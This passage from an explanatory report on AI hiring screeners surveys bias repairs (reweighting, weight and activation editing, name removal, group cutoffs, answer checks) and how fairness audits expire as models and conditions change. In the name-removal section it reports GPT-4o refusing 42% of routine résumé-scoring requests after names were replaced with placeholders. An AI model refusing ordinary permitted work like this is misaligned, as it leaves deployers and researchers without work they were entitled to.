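The weight is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 for the women hired and 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 for the men hired. After weighting, 40% of each sex counts as hired, so sex alone no longer helps the model predict who gets the job.

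Reweighting the records can't correct a bad decision in them. If the company wrongly turned down a capable woman, the model still learns from her application to reject people like her. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

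Paired rewriting, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of a sentence to the training data with the words that refer to a group swapped. "The nurse said she was tired" is repeated with "he", so "nurse" appears equally often with both. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, tested this on GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. The share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 65.6% to 63.3% for gender and hardly changed for race. The effect may have been small because they retrained a finished model, which had already learned from far more unswapped text. The method also needs words with an obvious counterpart, which a dialect or a historically Black college doesn't have.

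Filtering is the least predictable of these repairs. Yahia and colleagues compared data recipes and found that removing a source can reduce one kind of bias and increase another.

### Editing the weights

Xu and colleagues' own method, BiasEdit, changes a small part of a finished model. It uses sentences in threes, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a nonsense version with "fish". Small additional networks learn what to add to the weights so as to minimise

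L = L_d + λ × L_r

where L_d measures how differently the model treats the first two sentences, L_r measures how much the edit changes the probability of the nonsense one, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is there to protect the model's general command of language. The table shows the results for gender.

| Model | Preferred the stereotyped sentence | Preferred a sensible sentence to nonsense |
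|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6% to 49.4% | 93.4% to 84.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3% to 48.6% | 94.6% to 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% to 46.2% | 93.6% to 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% to 49.2% | 95.8% to 82.4% |

The edit nearly eliminated the preference, but Llama 3 then chose nonsense in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%. Its accuracy on a reading test also fell from 70% to 65%. Xu and colleagues report little or no effect on general abilities, which fits the other three models' scores on general tests better than Llama 3's. They did not test decisions about people, so an edited model might still treat job applicants unequally.

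In models of up to 3 billion parameters, *Fairness Pruning* locates individual neurons that react differently to demographic cues, but it leaves the repair to future work.

### Changing activations while the model reads

Karvonen and Marks edited activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text, after finding that instructions against bias failed once the prompt included realistic details. They had tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When they added text from Meta's careers page to the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

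Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also demanded candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks cut the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, since these might have explained why the gap favoured Black candidates. The gap stayed about the same size.

An instruction leaves the information about race in the model's activations and asks the model not to use it. The edit tries to remove the information itself:

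1. The researchers run the model on invented texts about people of two groups and record the average activations for each group at every layer.
2. They subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
3. They find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. As the model reads a real application, they move every activation v to the midpoint:

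v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

If texts about white people average 3 along the direction and texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2. Applications at 2.7 and 0.8 both move to 2. The rest of the activation doesn't change.

In four open models, this cut the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in all cases and under 1 in most. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts with more explicit cues. This matters for résumés because nobody can list every proxy in advance.

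On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. Using the midpoint was important, because setting the direction to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The trial compared only Black candidates with white candidates, and men with women. A company that uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet can't apply the method, because it has no access to the models' activations.

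### Giving less weight to biased reasoning

A different approach keeps the model as it is and changes how the software combines its answers. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to score reasoning for fairness. Llama models reasoned through about 4,400 questions from BBQ, the benchmark of questions about people. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each of the 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased, and the small model learned to predict those labels.

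To make a decision, the software has the main model reason through the case 32 times. It averages the fairness scores of the steps in each attempt, which gives a score r, and then takes a vote in which each attempt has a weight proportional to

exp(r / τ)

The setting τ controls how much fairness counts in the vote. In one case about a defendant's risk of reoffending, an attempt that ignored race scored 0.93 for fairness, and one that treated being Black as a risk factor scored 0.70. The first attempt gets about 3.2 times the weight of the second when τ is 0.2, and about 12 billion times the weight when τ is 0.01. At 0.01, the vote is almost the same as picking the fairest attempt.

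With a small Llama model, the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with no significant loss of accuracy. An instruction to avoid biased reasoning also reduced some gaps but greatly lowered accuracy. In a test on moderating online comments, the gap in error rates between comments that mentioned Muslims and those that mentioned Christians started above 60 points and fell by more than 10, so most of it remained. With a Mistral model, one of the two fairness measures for defendants got worse.

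The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human labels on 75% of a sample, while humans agreed with one another on 88%. The model tended to mark any mention of a group as biased, even when the step only repeated a fact from the case. In one example from Hall and colleagues, an attempt that mentioned a stereotype and then set it aside scored slightly lower than one that relied on the stereotype.

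A more basic limit is that the method can only catch bias that appears in the reasoning. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either one, so a fairness score would have missed the bias.

### Instructions and name removal, side by side

Most deployers can change only the software, and the easiest changes are to add an instruction or remove the person's name. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared these two changes in Japan. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 in Japanese.

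In one condition, the models were instructed to ignore the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. In the other, a separate program replaced every name with a placeholder before the résumé was given to the model.

| Method | Women's advantage, in points out of 10 | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.162 | |
| Instruction to ignore name and gender | 0.137 | The gap widened in Llama 3.3 70B |
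| Name removed | About zero | GPT-4o refused 42% of requests |

The fall from 0.162 to 0.137 is small enough to be due to chance. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might do better, but the result agrees with Karvonen and Marks's. A likely reason is that the effect of an instruction to be fair depends on what the model treats as bias, as *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* points out. If a model doesn't treat a slight preference for women as bias, the instruction won't lead it to correct that preference.

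Removing the name was bound to work in this experiment because the male and female versions of each résumé were otherwise identical. Without the name, the model received the same text twice. It still gave different scores in 17% of those pairs, even at temperature 0, so some variation in scores is noise. Real men and women write résumés that differ in other ways, and the experiment can't show what happens then. Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of that comparison because of unexpected refusals, which they attribute to a clash between the placeholder and the model's safety filter.

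All the models in the study also used structured scoring, rating candidates on set criteria (relevance to the role, professional experience and fit with Japanese workplace culture) as well as overall. Women still scored 0.14 points higher on cultural fit, so the set criteria did not prevent the gap. Without a comparison with unstructured scoring, it is unclear whether they made it smaller.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

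A résumé without a name can still suggest the applicant's gender, because several weak clues together can be strong evidence. The warehouse job has 350 applicants, 150 women and 200 men. Suppose 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a career gap. Then 45 women and 20 men have one, so an applicant with a gap has a 69% probability of being a woman. If 8% of the women and 1% of the men also mention netball, and the two clues are unrelated within each group, the probability for an applicant with both rises to 95%.

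Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés with no names, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version mentioned Tamil and another baking.

Models identified ethnicity from the résumés almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00, and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. (F1 combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) They inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men did best, although the qualifications were the same. Asking for a short explanation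 before the score did not reliably reduce the disparity, and increased it in some models.

Tan and colleagues chose their details from common stereotypes, so a person's group is probably harder to infer from an ordinary résumé. Chen and Xiao also found in Sydney that a model that recognises a group doesn't always penalise it. But the Singapore results mean that an employer can't assume anonymous applications are safe from discrimination.

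The company could also delete hobbies, since they have little to do with running a warehouse shift. Deciding whether to delete languages is harder, because a supervisor who speaks the staff's language may be better at the job. Each deletion removes some evidence of ability along with the clue. The list of justified attributes in the fairness requirement determines which details should stay.

### Separate cutoffs for each group

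Software can also adjust the decisions without changing the scores. In the screener, 50% of men and 36% of women reach 70 points, and a lower cutoff for women would equalise the pass rates. But a man and a woman with the same score between the two cutoffs would then get different results because of their sex, which is disparate treatment in the sense used earlier. The company would also need to know every applicant's sex.

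Narla tested a tool that sets such cutoffs automatically, using eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. The evaluations measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. The models were ordinary statistical classifiers, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

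| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law students, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| School pupils, random forest | 23.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

Most of the failures at the high end came from measurement problems. One criminal justice dataset had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in its test set, so a single person could swing the result. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was the random forest for school pupils. The tool had chosen its cutoffs on the model's training records, where the model's predictions were unrealistically good. Choosing the cutoffs on separate records reduced the gap to 0.7 points.

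The harm at the low end is harder to explain away. The evidence is thin, because two of the three cases that got worse were the farm loans, which compared types of business instead of groups of people. But a tool that moves cutoffs to remove a gap of 0.9 points is mostly reacting to noise.

A repair can also make a model treat groups more equally while leaving the disadvantaged group worse off. One model for consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the borrowers with the lowest incomes as for those with the highest. After a tool adjusted the model to even out these predictions, the ratio was 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from the tool's other goal, equal accuracy on defaults and repayments, and Narla did not separate the effects of the two goals.

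The loss of accuracy also varied widely. On the law students' data, three models improved parity by nearly the same amount, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and another lost 16. A company should therefore measure its gap before adjusting any cutoff, and check each group's actual rates afterwards.

### Checks on prompts and answers

Some software inspects each request before the model answers. In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) used 12,801 examples to train a classifier that flags prompts on sensitive topics such as disability or religion. A company could use such a classifier to send an applicant's question about disability to a member of staff. It would do little to prevent discrimination when screening applications, because a routine application for a warehouse job isn't a sensitive prompt.

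Other software checks the answer. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027) built a loop in which one model writes an answer, a second checks it against 15 ethical guidelines, and a third rewrites it if it fails the check. The second model receives only the answer, so that the rest of the conversation can't affect the check. They tested the loop on 262 prompts designed to provoke biased replies, using GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in every combination of roles.

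Every answer eventually passed, but a model judged what counted as a pass, and no person checked whether the final answers were fair or still useful. The number of violations ranged from 221 when Claude filled all three roles to 1,763 when Claude wrote the answers and GPT judged and rewrote them. Most answers needed one or two rounds, but one took 144, too many for an applicant waiting for a reply.

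A judge that reads one answer at a time could catch a stereotyped summary but not an unequal score, which is visible only in comparison with other scores.

### Human reviewers and biased recommendations

Many employers rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works with 528 people recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

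In the first round, participants saw only the résumés. In later rounds they also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made these recommendations neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. Participants had to pick an odd number of people, so each choice favoured one side. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Share of recommendations that favoured white candidates | Share of choices that favoured white candidates |
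|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 0% | 9% |

When the system was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preference almost exactly. They resisted slightly only when it never recommended anyone from one group. Even participants who called the recommendations poor largely followed them. When the system recommended only non-white candidates, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without recommendations.

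Following the advice was reasonable, since the candidates were equally good, time was short, and a recommendation is a convenient way to break a tie. Each choice was also defensible by itself, because the bias showed up only across many rounds and no participant saw more than four. A recruiter working through a stack of applications has much the same problem. Professional recruiters might do better than these participants, most of whom had little or no hiring experience, but such experience made no clear difference in this experiment.

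Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations before they chose. Their choices went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. People chose evenly when they saw no recommendations, which is a more promising lead. The company could have its recruiter judge each application before seeing the score, and also give her a random sample of rejected applications. Wilson and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

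### When a repair reverses the gap

A repair can overcorrect and favor the group it was meant to help. Suppose a model scores women 3 points too low for warehouse jobs and scores them fairly for office jobs. If the provider's training raises women's scores by 3 points for every job, the warehouse gap disappears, but women gain an unearned 3-point lead for office jobs. With equal numbers of each job, the average gap changes from 1.5 points against women to 1.5 points against men. A tester who checked only whether women were still behind would miss the new bias against men.

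Overcorrection is a risk whenever a repair counteracts a model's bias without removing the cue that triggers it. The model still detects the applicant's sex, and the correction cancels the bias only in some situations. Removing the cue from the text or moving the activations to a midpoint avoids this difficulty, whereas BiasEdit depends on making a correction of the right size. For Mistral it went slightly too far, from 70% to 46%. That is still closer to an even split than before, so a small overcorrection can be an improvement. Many hiring tests of recent models have found gaps in favour of women and Black applicants, which may be overcorrection on a larger scale.

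The screener's requirement limits the difference in either direction, although some people would welcome a gap in favour of groups that face discrimination elsewhere. An employer could argue openly for such a gap as a policy, but an accidental gap is a poor way to carry out that policy, because nobody has chosen how large it should be or which jobs it should apply to.

### Which repair reaches which cause

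A repair works only if it addresses the cause of the disparity and acts at or after the point where the disparity arises. The company can find that point by changing one part of the screener at a time, and then choose a repair from the table.

| Cause of the disparity | Repairs that can reach it | Repairs likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to names | Removing names; editing activations | Instructions to be fair |
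| The model reacts to proxies such as hobbies or colleges | Removing details the job doesn't need; editing activations | Removing only the name |
| Stereotyped associations from the training text | Paired rewriting; editing weights | Deleting a single source |
| Stereotypes in the model's written reasoning or answers | Fairness reward model; checks on answers | Removing names, if the stereotype concerns something else |
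| Instructions or retrieved documents that favour one group | Rewriting or replacing them | Editing the model |
| A cutoff that enlarges a small difference in scores | Moving the cutoff for everyone; separate cutoffs, where lawful | Checks on single answers |
| A reviewer who follows biased recommendations | Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided | Adding another reviewer who sees the same score |
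| The software predicts the wrong thing | Choosing a different target | Every repair that keeps the target |

The easiest cause to fix is often in the deployer's instructions to the model. If the screener's instructions require an unbroken career, the deployer can delete that requirement for free and without access to the model. The last cause in the table is the hardest to fix. Neither balancing the data nor removing names would have repaired the hospital program, which predicted costs instead of medical need.

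## Why a passed fairness test expires

Suppose the distribution company repairs its screener and reruns the name test, and the screener passes. The fairness requirement still applies to every later application, but the result shows only that the screener, as it was that day, met the limit then in force on the applications in the test. An employer that relies on the result a year later assumes that nothing important has changed.

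The model, the software around it, the people it screens, the conditions it's used in, and what people accept as fair can all change. These changes won't always make the screener less fair, and some will shrink a gap, but the company can't know what has happened without checking.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show why past results can't establish that a system will stay fair. They treat decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias may change. Someone who records every toss knows exactly what share has come up heads so far. But if the coin can change in any way, no record is long enough to predict the long-run share, because someone could swap a coin that has always landed tails for one that always lands heads. An auditor who makes a claim about future decisions must therefore assume something about how the system will change. When another company serves the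 model, that means assuming something about the company's plans.

### The model behind the name

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one fairness test over 13 months to see how long its results would last. Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the model behaves differently, for example because the provider has changed a safety filter, a default setting or the computers it runs on. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name.

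The models played a venture capitalist. Each prompt contained a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, with the founder's name and university, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Each of the 36 names suggested a man or woman of one of six origins. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and a less prestigious one in each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using models from five providers and 248,400 calls in all.

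The largest effect was a preference for founders from the elite universities. Education is not a protected characteristic, and an investor might have good reasons for such a preference. Facchini chose this effect because it was large and appeared in every model, which makes changes easier to see.

By September 2026, three of the four models first tested were unavailable. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, which refers to a version meant to stay fixed. The table shows how much more or less GPT-4.1 invested in one kind of founder than in another, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

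| Comparison | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese and white American names | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish and white American names | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx and white American names | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma and white American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
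| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Over the year, the elite founders' advantage fell from €16,950 to €12,966. The advantage for French names disappeared, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank by 60% and 79%. Tested together, the nine differences had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But when Facchini based the statistics on the 36 names instead of the thousands of calls, and corrected for nine comparisons, no single change was statistically significant, so it is less certain which of the differences changed.

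The October run gives a rough idea of how much the figures ordinarily vary. The elite advantage changed by 0.01 in those five weeks and by 0.10 over the year. The figures for women and for Latinx names changed about as much in the five weeks as over the whole year, so those changes may be ordinary variation.

The prompts in 2025 and 2026 were identical, which rules out a change in wording. The outputs can't show whether OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or had quietly substituted another model. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights.

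A company whose model disappears usually moves to the provider's next one. The following table compares each original model with its successor.

| Provider | Elite advantage in euros | Elite advantage in standard deviations | Women's advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 to 24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.15 |
| Google | 32,141 to 21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
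| DeepSeek | 31,421 to 75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| Mistral | 24,084 to 19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

Every successor favoured women and still favoured elite founders. The sizes of these preferences differed considerably, but only the DeepSeek changes remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day and the models in each of the other pairs a year apart.

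Changing the measure can also reverse the conclusion. Between Mistral's older and newer models, the elite advantage fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

DeepSeek's result would have misled an auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders. The gap in those amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the bias had shifted from how much founders received to whether they received anything. The gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

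Changes can also come quickly. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage nearly doubled in euros between September and October 2026, but Facchini repeated each model only once, so this could be variation between runs. Google's change is better documented. Since 8 October 2026, the company has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The elite advantage was 0.41 for the older model in September and 0.61 for the newer one in October, and the advantage for women was 0.25 and 0.47 respectively. A fund that kept using the old name would have started getting the newer model's decisions without changing its own software.

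### What the persistence of a bias does and doesn't tell a tester

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October, Facchini also tried pitches from five other industries, such as fintech and climate technology, and found a significant preference in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Facchini concludes that a bias can persist across a whole class of models, but an audit is evidence about only one model on one date, and the provider decides when that evidence expires. Facchini calls this a theory of evidence anchoring and recommends auditing a provider's successive models as a class.

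Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can't count as an independent test of it. Only the prediction about the different pitches came before the data. The theory also fits some biases better than others. The preference for French names vanished within one model, and the race gaps in hiring tests have reversed between models. The distribution company could use a class audit to learn which biases to look for, but it would still have to measure them in the model it uses.

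An update doesn't always change the property that an auditor measured. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a mathematical method for finding which new models would preserve it. The owner gives the auditor a set of models it might switch to, and the auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to identify those with the same gap in selection rates. The owner can then switch to any of these without invalidating the audit result. The method depends on the owner disclosing the candidates in advance, which a deployer can't count on from a commercial provider. A new model with the same gap may still reject different people.

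### How much warning a deployer gets

Facchini also read the documentation and terms of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood in late October 2026.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a model | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which closes in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |
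| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare the promised notice period with the actual one in two cases, and in both the customer got half of what was promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Providers state these periods in documentation they can edit, and none of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

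These periods cover retirements and redirects. Providers don't always date smaller changes in how they serve an existing model. Anthropic gave a date for Fable 5's new safety filter, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the dates of its infrastructure changes, so a deployer may discover version drift only by testing.

### Changes in the surrounding software

The deployer also changes its own software, often without thinking of it as a change. Zhou points out that new instructions, a different way of retrieving documents or an updated document collection can alter a product's behaviour even when its code stays the same. In the screener, a recruiter might replace one of the three profiles of past supervisors because that person has left. Every later applicant's score would then depend on the new profile.

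Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue for evaluating the whole set of rules a system uses to decide when to look something up, which model to call and when to involve a person. They note that a system close to its capacity may shorten the text it sends, retrieve fewer documents or skip a check. If the screener cut long applications short on busy days, it would put applicants who list their safety certificates at the end at a disadvantage, and a test on a quiet evening would miss the problem.

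### When the world moves and the software stands still

A system can also become more or less fair while every part of it stays the same. Suppose the screener passes 50% of applicants without a career gap but only 20% of those with one. If 10% of men and 30% of women have a gap, 47% of the men and 41% of the women pass, for a selection-rate ratio of 0.87. Then a local factory that mostly employed women closes, and some months later 45% of the women who apply have a gap. Their pass rate falls to 36.5% and the ratio to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, though a name test would give the same result as before.

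*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured such a movement in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county estimates what each home is worth and taxes the owner accordingly. It has long overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid a higher rate of tax on their homes' true value. The county revalues each of its three areas only once every three years, while market prices keep changing.

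Suppose a system values a $100,000 home at $110,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. If the cheaper home's market price then rises to $120,000 and the other's doesn't change, the cheaper home's valuation goes from 110% of its market price to about 92%, while the other's stays at 90%. The unfairness almost disappears, even though neither valuation has changed in dollars.

Much the same happened in the southern suburbs, where prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Liu measures unfairness by the slope of the ratio of the county's value to the sale price against the sale price, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes are treated alike. With the 2017 valuations still in force, the slope went from −0.46 to −0.38. For a home that sold for twice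 as much as another, the county's value as a share of the price had been about 27% lower, and was now about 23% lower. Even perfect valuations would leave some slope, because a home that happens to sell for an unusually high price looks undervalued.

The county then introduced a machine-learning model (not a language model) one area at a time. In Chicago in 2021, it removed about half of the slope. In the southern suburbs in 2023, it had no detectable effect. Part of the unfairness there had already disappeared. The boom also stalled that year in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest, so the new valuations were too high in many of the places the reform was meant to help. Someone who had evaluated only one of these areas would have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changes in the housing market.

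Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, found similar changes in medicine. They trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict which patients would die, return to hospital or get pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models for ten years. The study covered 1.74 million operations. When they left the models unchanged, the gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients.

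The researchers also kept a second copy of each model and updated it whenever its predicted risks drifted from actual outcomes across all patients. Updating returned the gap in accuracy between men and women to about its original size for hospital returns, reduced its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia updates improved the predicted risks more for men than for women, which brought back a gap that had been closing. About nine in ten patients were men, so an update fitted to all patients mostly suits men. Updating a model to keep it accurate therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays fair.

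### Decisions that return as data

The software's own decisions cause some of the changes in the world. Suppose the distribution company replaces the three supervisors' profiles each year with those of recent hires who did well. If the screener passes mostly men, most of the new profiles will describe men, and the model will compare next year's applicants with them. A small initial preference for men could grow this way even if the provider never changed the model.

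Feedback can damage the tests as well. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes software that suggests products or films and gets user responses only to the items it recommends. Adding those responses to the training data strengthens the original bias, and adding them to the test data makes the bias harder to see. The screener has the same problem, because the company learns how well people work only if it hires them. A test set made from past hires would contain nobody the screener had wrongly rejected.

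People whom the software serves badly may also stop using it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers less well. If those speakers give up on the product, later training data will come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may serve non-native speakers even worse. The company's chatbot for applicants could lose users in the same way, and its average rating might rise once those users had left.

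*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a much wider loop, in which biased answers influence people's decisions and the results end up in the text that trains the next model. That loop would be slow and hard to trace, since so much other text goes into training. A company can trace the narrower loop through its own documents by checking where they came from.

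### When people revise what counts as fair

The same outputs can pass a fairness test one year and no longer pass the next because the standard has changed. In the earlier example of a test record, the screener had a gap of 0.6 percentage points between white-sounding and Black-sounding names, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.7. It passes because the whole interval is within the 2-point limit. If the company accepts the criticism of that limit and lowers it to 1 point, the interval extends beyond the new limit and the verdict becomes "insufficient information".

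Standards change for practical reasons as well as moral ones. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (2021) describes an imaginary supermarket's online shop during a pandemic. At first, the rule is that all shoppers have equal access to goods. When queues form and some older people struggle to get online, the supermarket gives them priority between 10 am and 1 pm on working days. When stocks run low, it limits everyone to 20 items. The government then requires shops to sell health-related goods without restriction.

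Each rule is a reasonable attempt at fairness, but the rules conflict. Priority for older people breaks the rule of equal access, and the 20-item limit can stop someone from buying medicine. The limit might be fair during a shortage but unfair to large families afterward.

*On Adaptive Fairness* proposes that software should record each rule, who asked for it, whom it affects and what data it uses, so that it can detect conflicts while running. For instance, the shop could enforce the priority hours by removing items from younger people's baskets or by blocking those people from the site. Under this method, blocking them is preferable because it doesn't change their orders and so appears not to conflict with the government's rule about health goods. But people who can't get onto the site can't buy medicine either. The record is useful for finding rules that may conflict, but people still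 have to judge whether they do and which should take priority.

In a company, changes to fairness requirements are more likely to come from applicants, staff, customers or the courts. A requirement that covered only race and sex may have to cover disability too, and the old test provides no evidence about whether the software discriminates against disabled people.

### A working routine

Rerunning the original test will detect only some of these changes.

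| What has changed | Example in the screener | Would the old test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider redirects the name to a newer model | Yes |
| Software | A recruiter replaces the supervisors' profiles | Yes, if the test runs through the whole screener |
| People and conditions | More women with career gaps apply | No, because the old applications don't reflect this |
| Accepted standard | The company lowers its limit from 2 points to 1 | Only if the company compares the result with the new limit |

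The company therefore needs two sets of test cases. The first is a regression set, a fixed collection of tests that software engineers rerun after every change to check that nothing has got worse. For the screener, this could be the 2,000 past applications under two sets of names. Because these applications never change, a different result suggests a change in the model or the software. The second set, drawn from recent applications, shows whether the screener also treats current applicants alike. The company should keep the exact text it sent to the model, as Facchini did, so it can rule out a change in the test itself.

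Every decision needs a record of the model name the company requested, the version the provider reported using, the settings, the instructions and the retrieved documents. In 2025, the program in Facchini's study did not store the reported version, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to confirm that GPT-4.1 had given the answers.

Complaints can reveal problems that no test was designed to find. An applicant might report that the screener ignored a safety certificate from abroad, which nobody had thought to include in the test applications. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common a problem is, and most people who are treated unfairly never learn how others fared. But the company can resubmit the application with only the disputed detail changed and, if the score changes, add similar cases to the regression set.

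The requirement already calls for a new test after certain events, such as a change of instructions. The company can add other events to the list: a retirement notice, a redirect, an unfamiliar version in the records, a confirmed complaint, and a marked change in who applies. Somebody has to read the provider's announcements, and Facchini advises treating them as a reason to audit again instead of leaving them to the IT department. A redirect may come with three days' notice, so the company must be able to run its regression set in that time.

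Finally, somebody needs the authority to switch the screener off and have recruiters take over, as the requirement provides. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, researchers and policymakers have yet to settle when a change in fairness should pause a medical tool. Hospitals have paused tools for other reasons. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis-detection model that was temporarily disabled after it produced 43% more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic. An employer can decide in advance when to switch its screener off, while nobody is under pressure to fill a vacancy.

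### An alarm for slow changes

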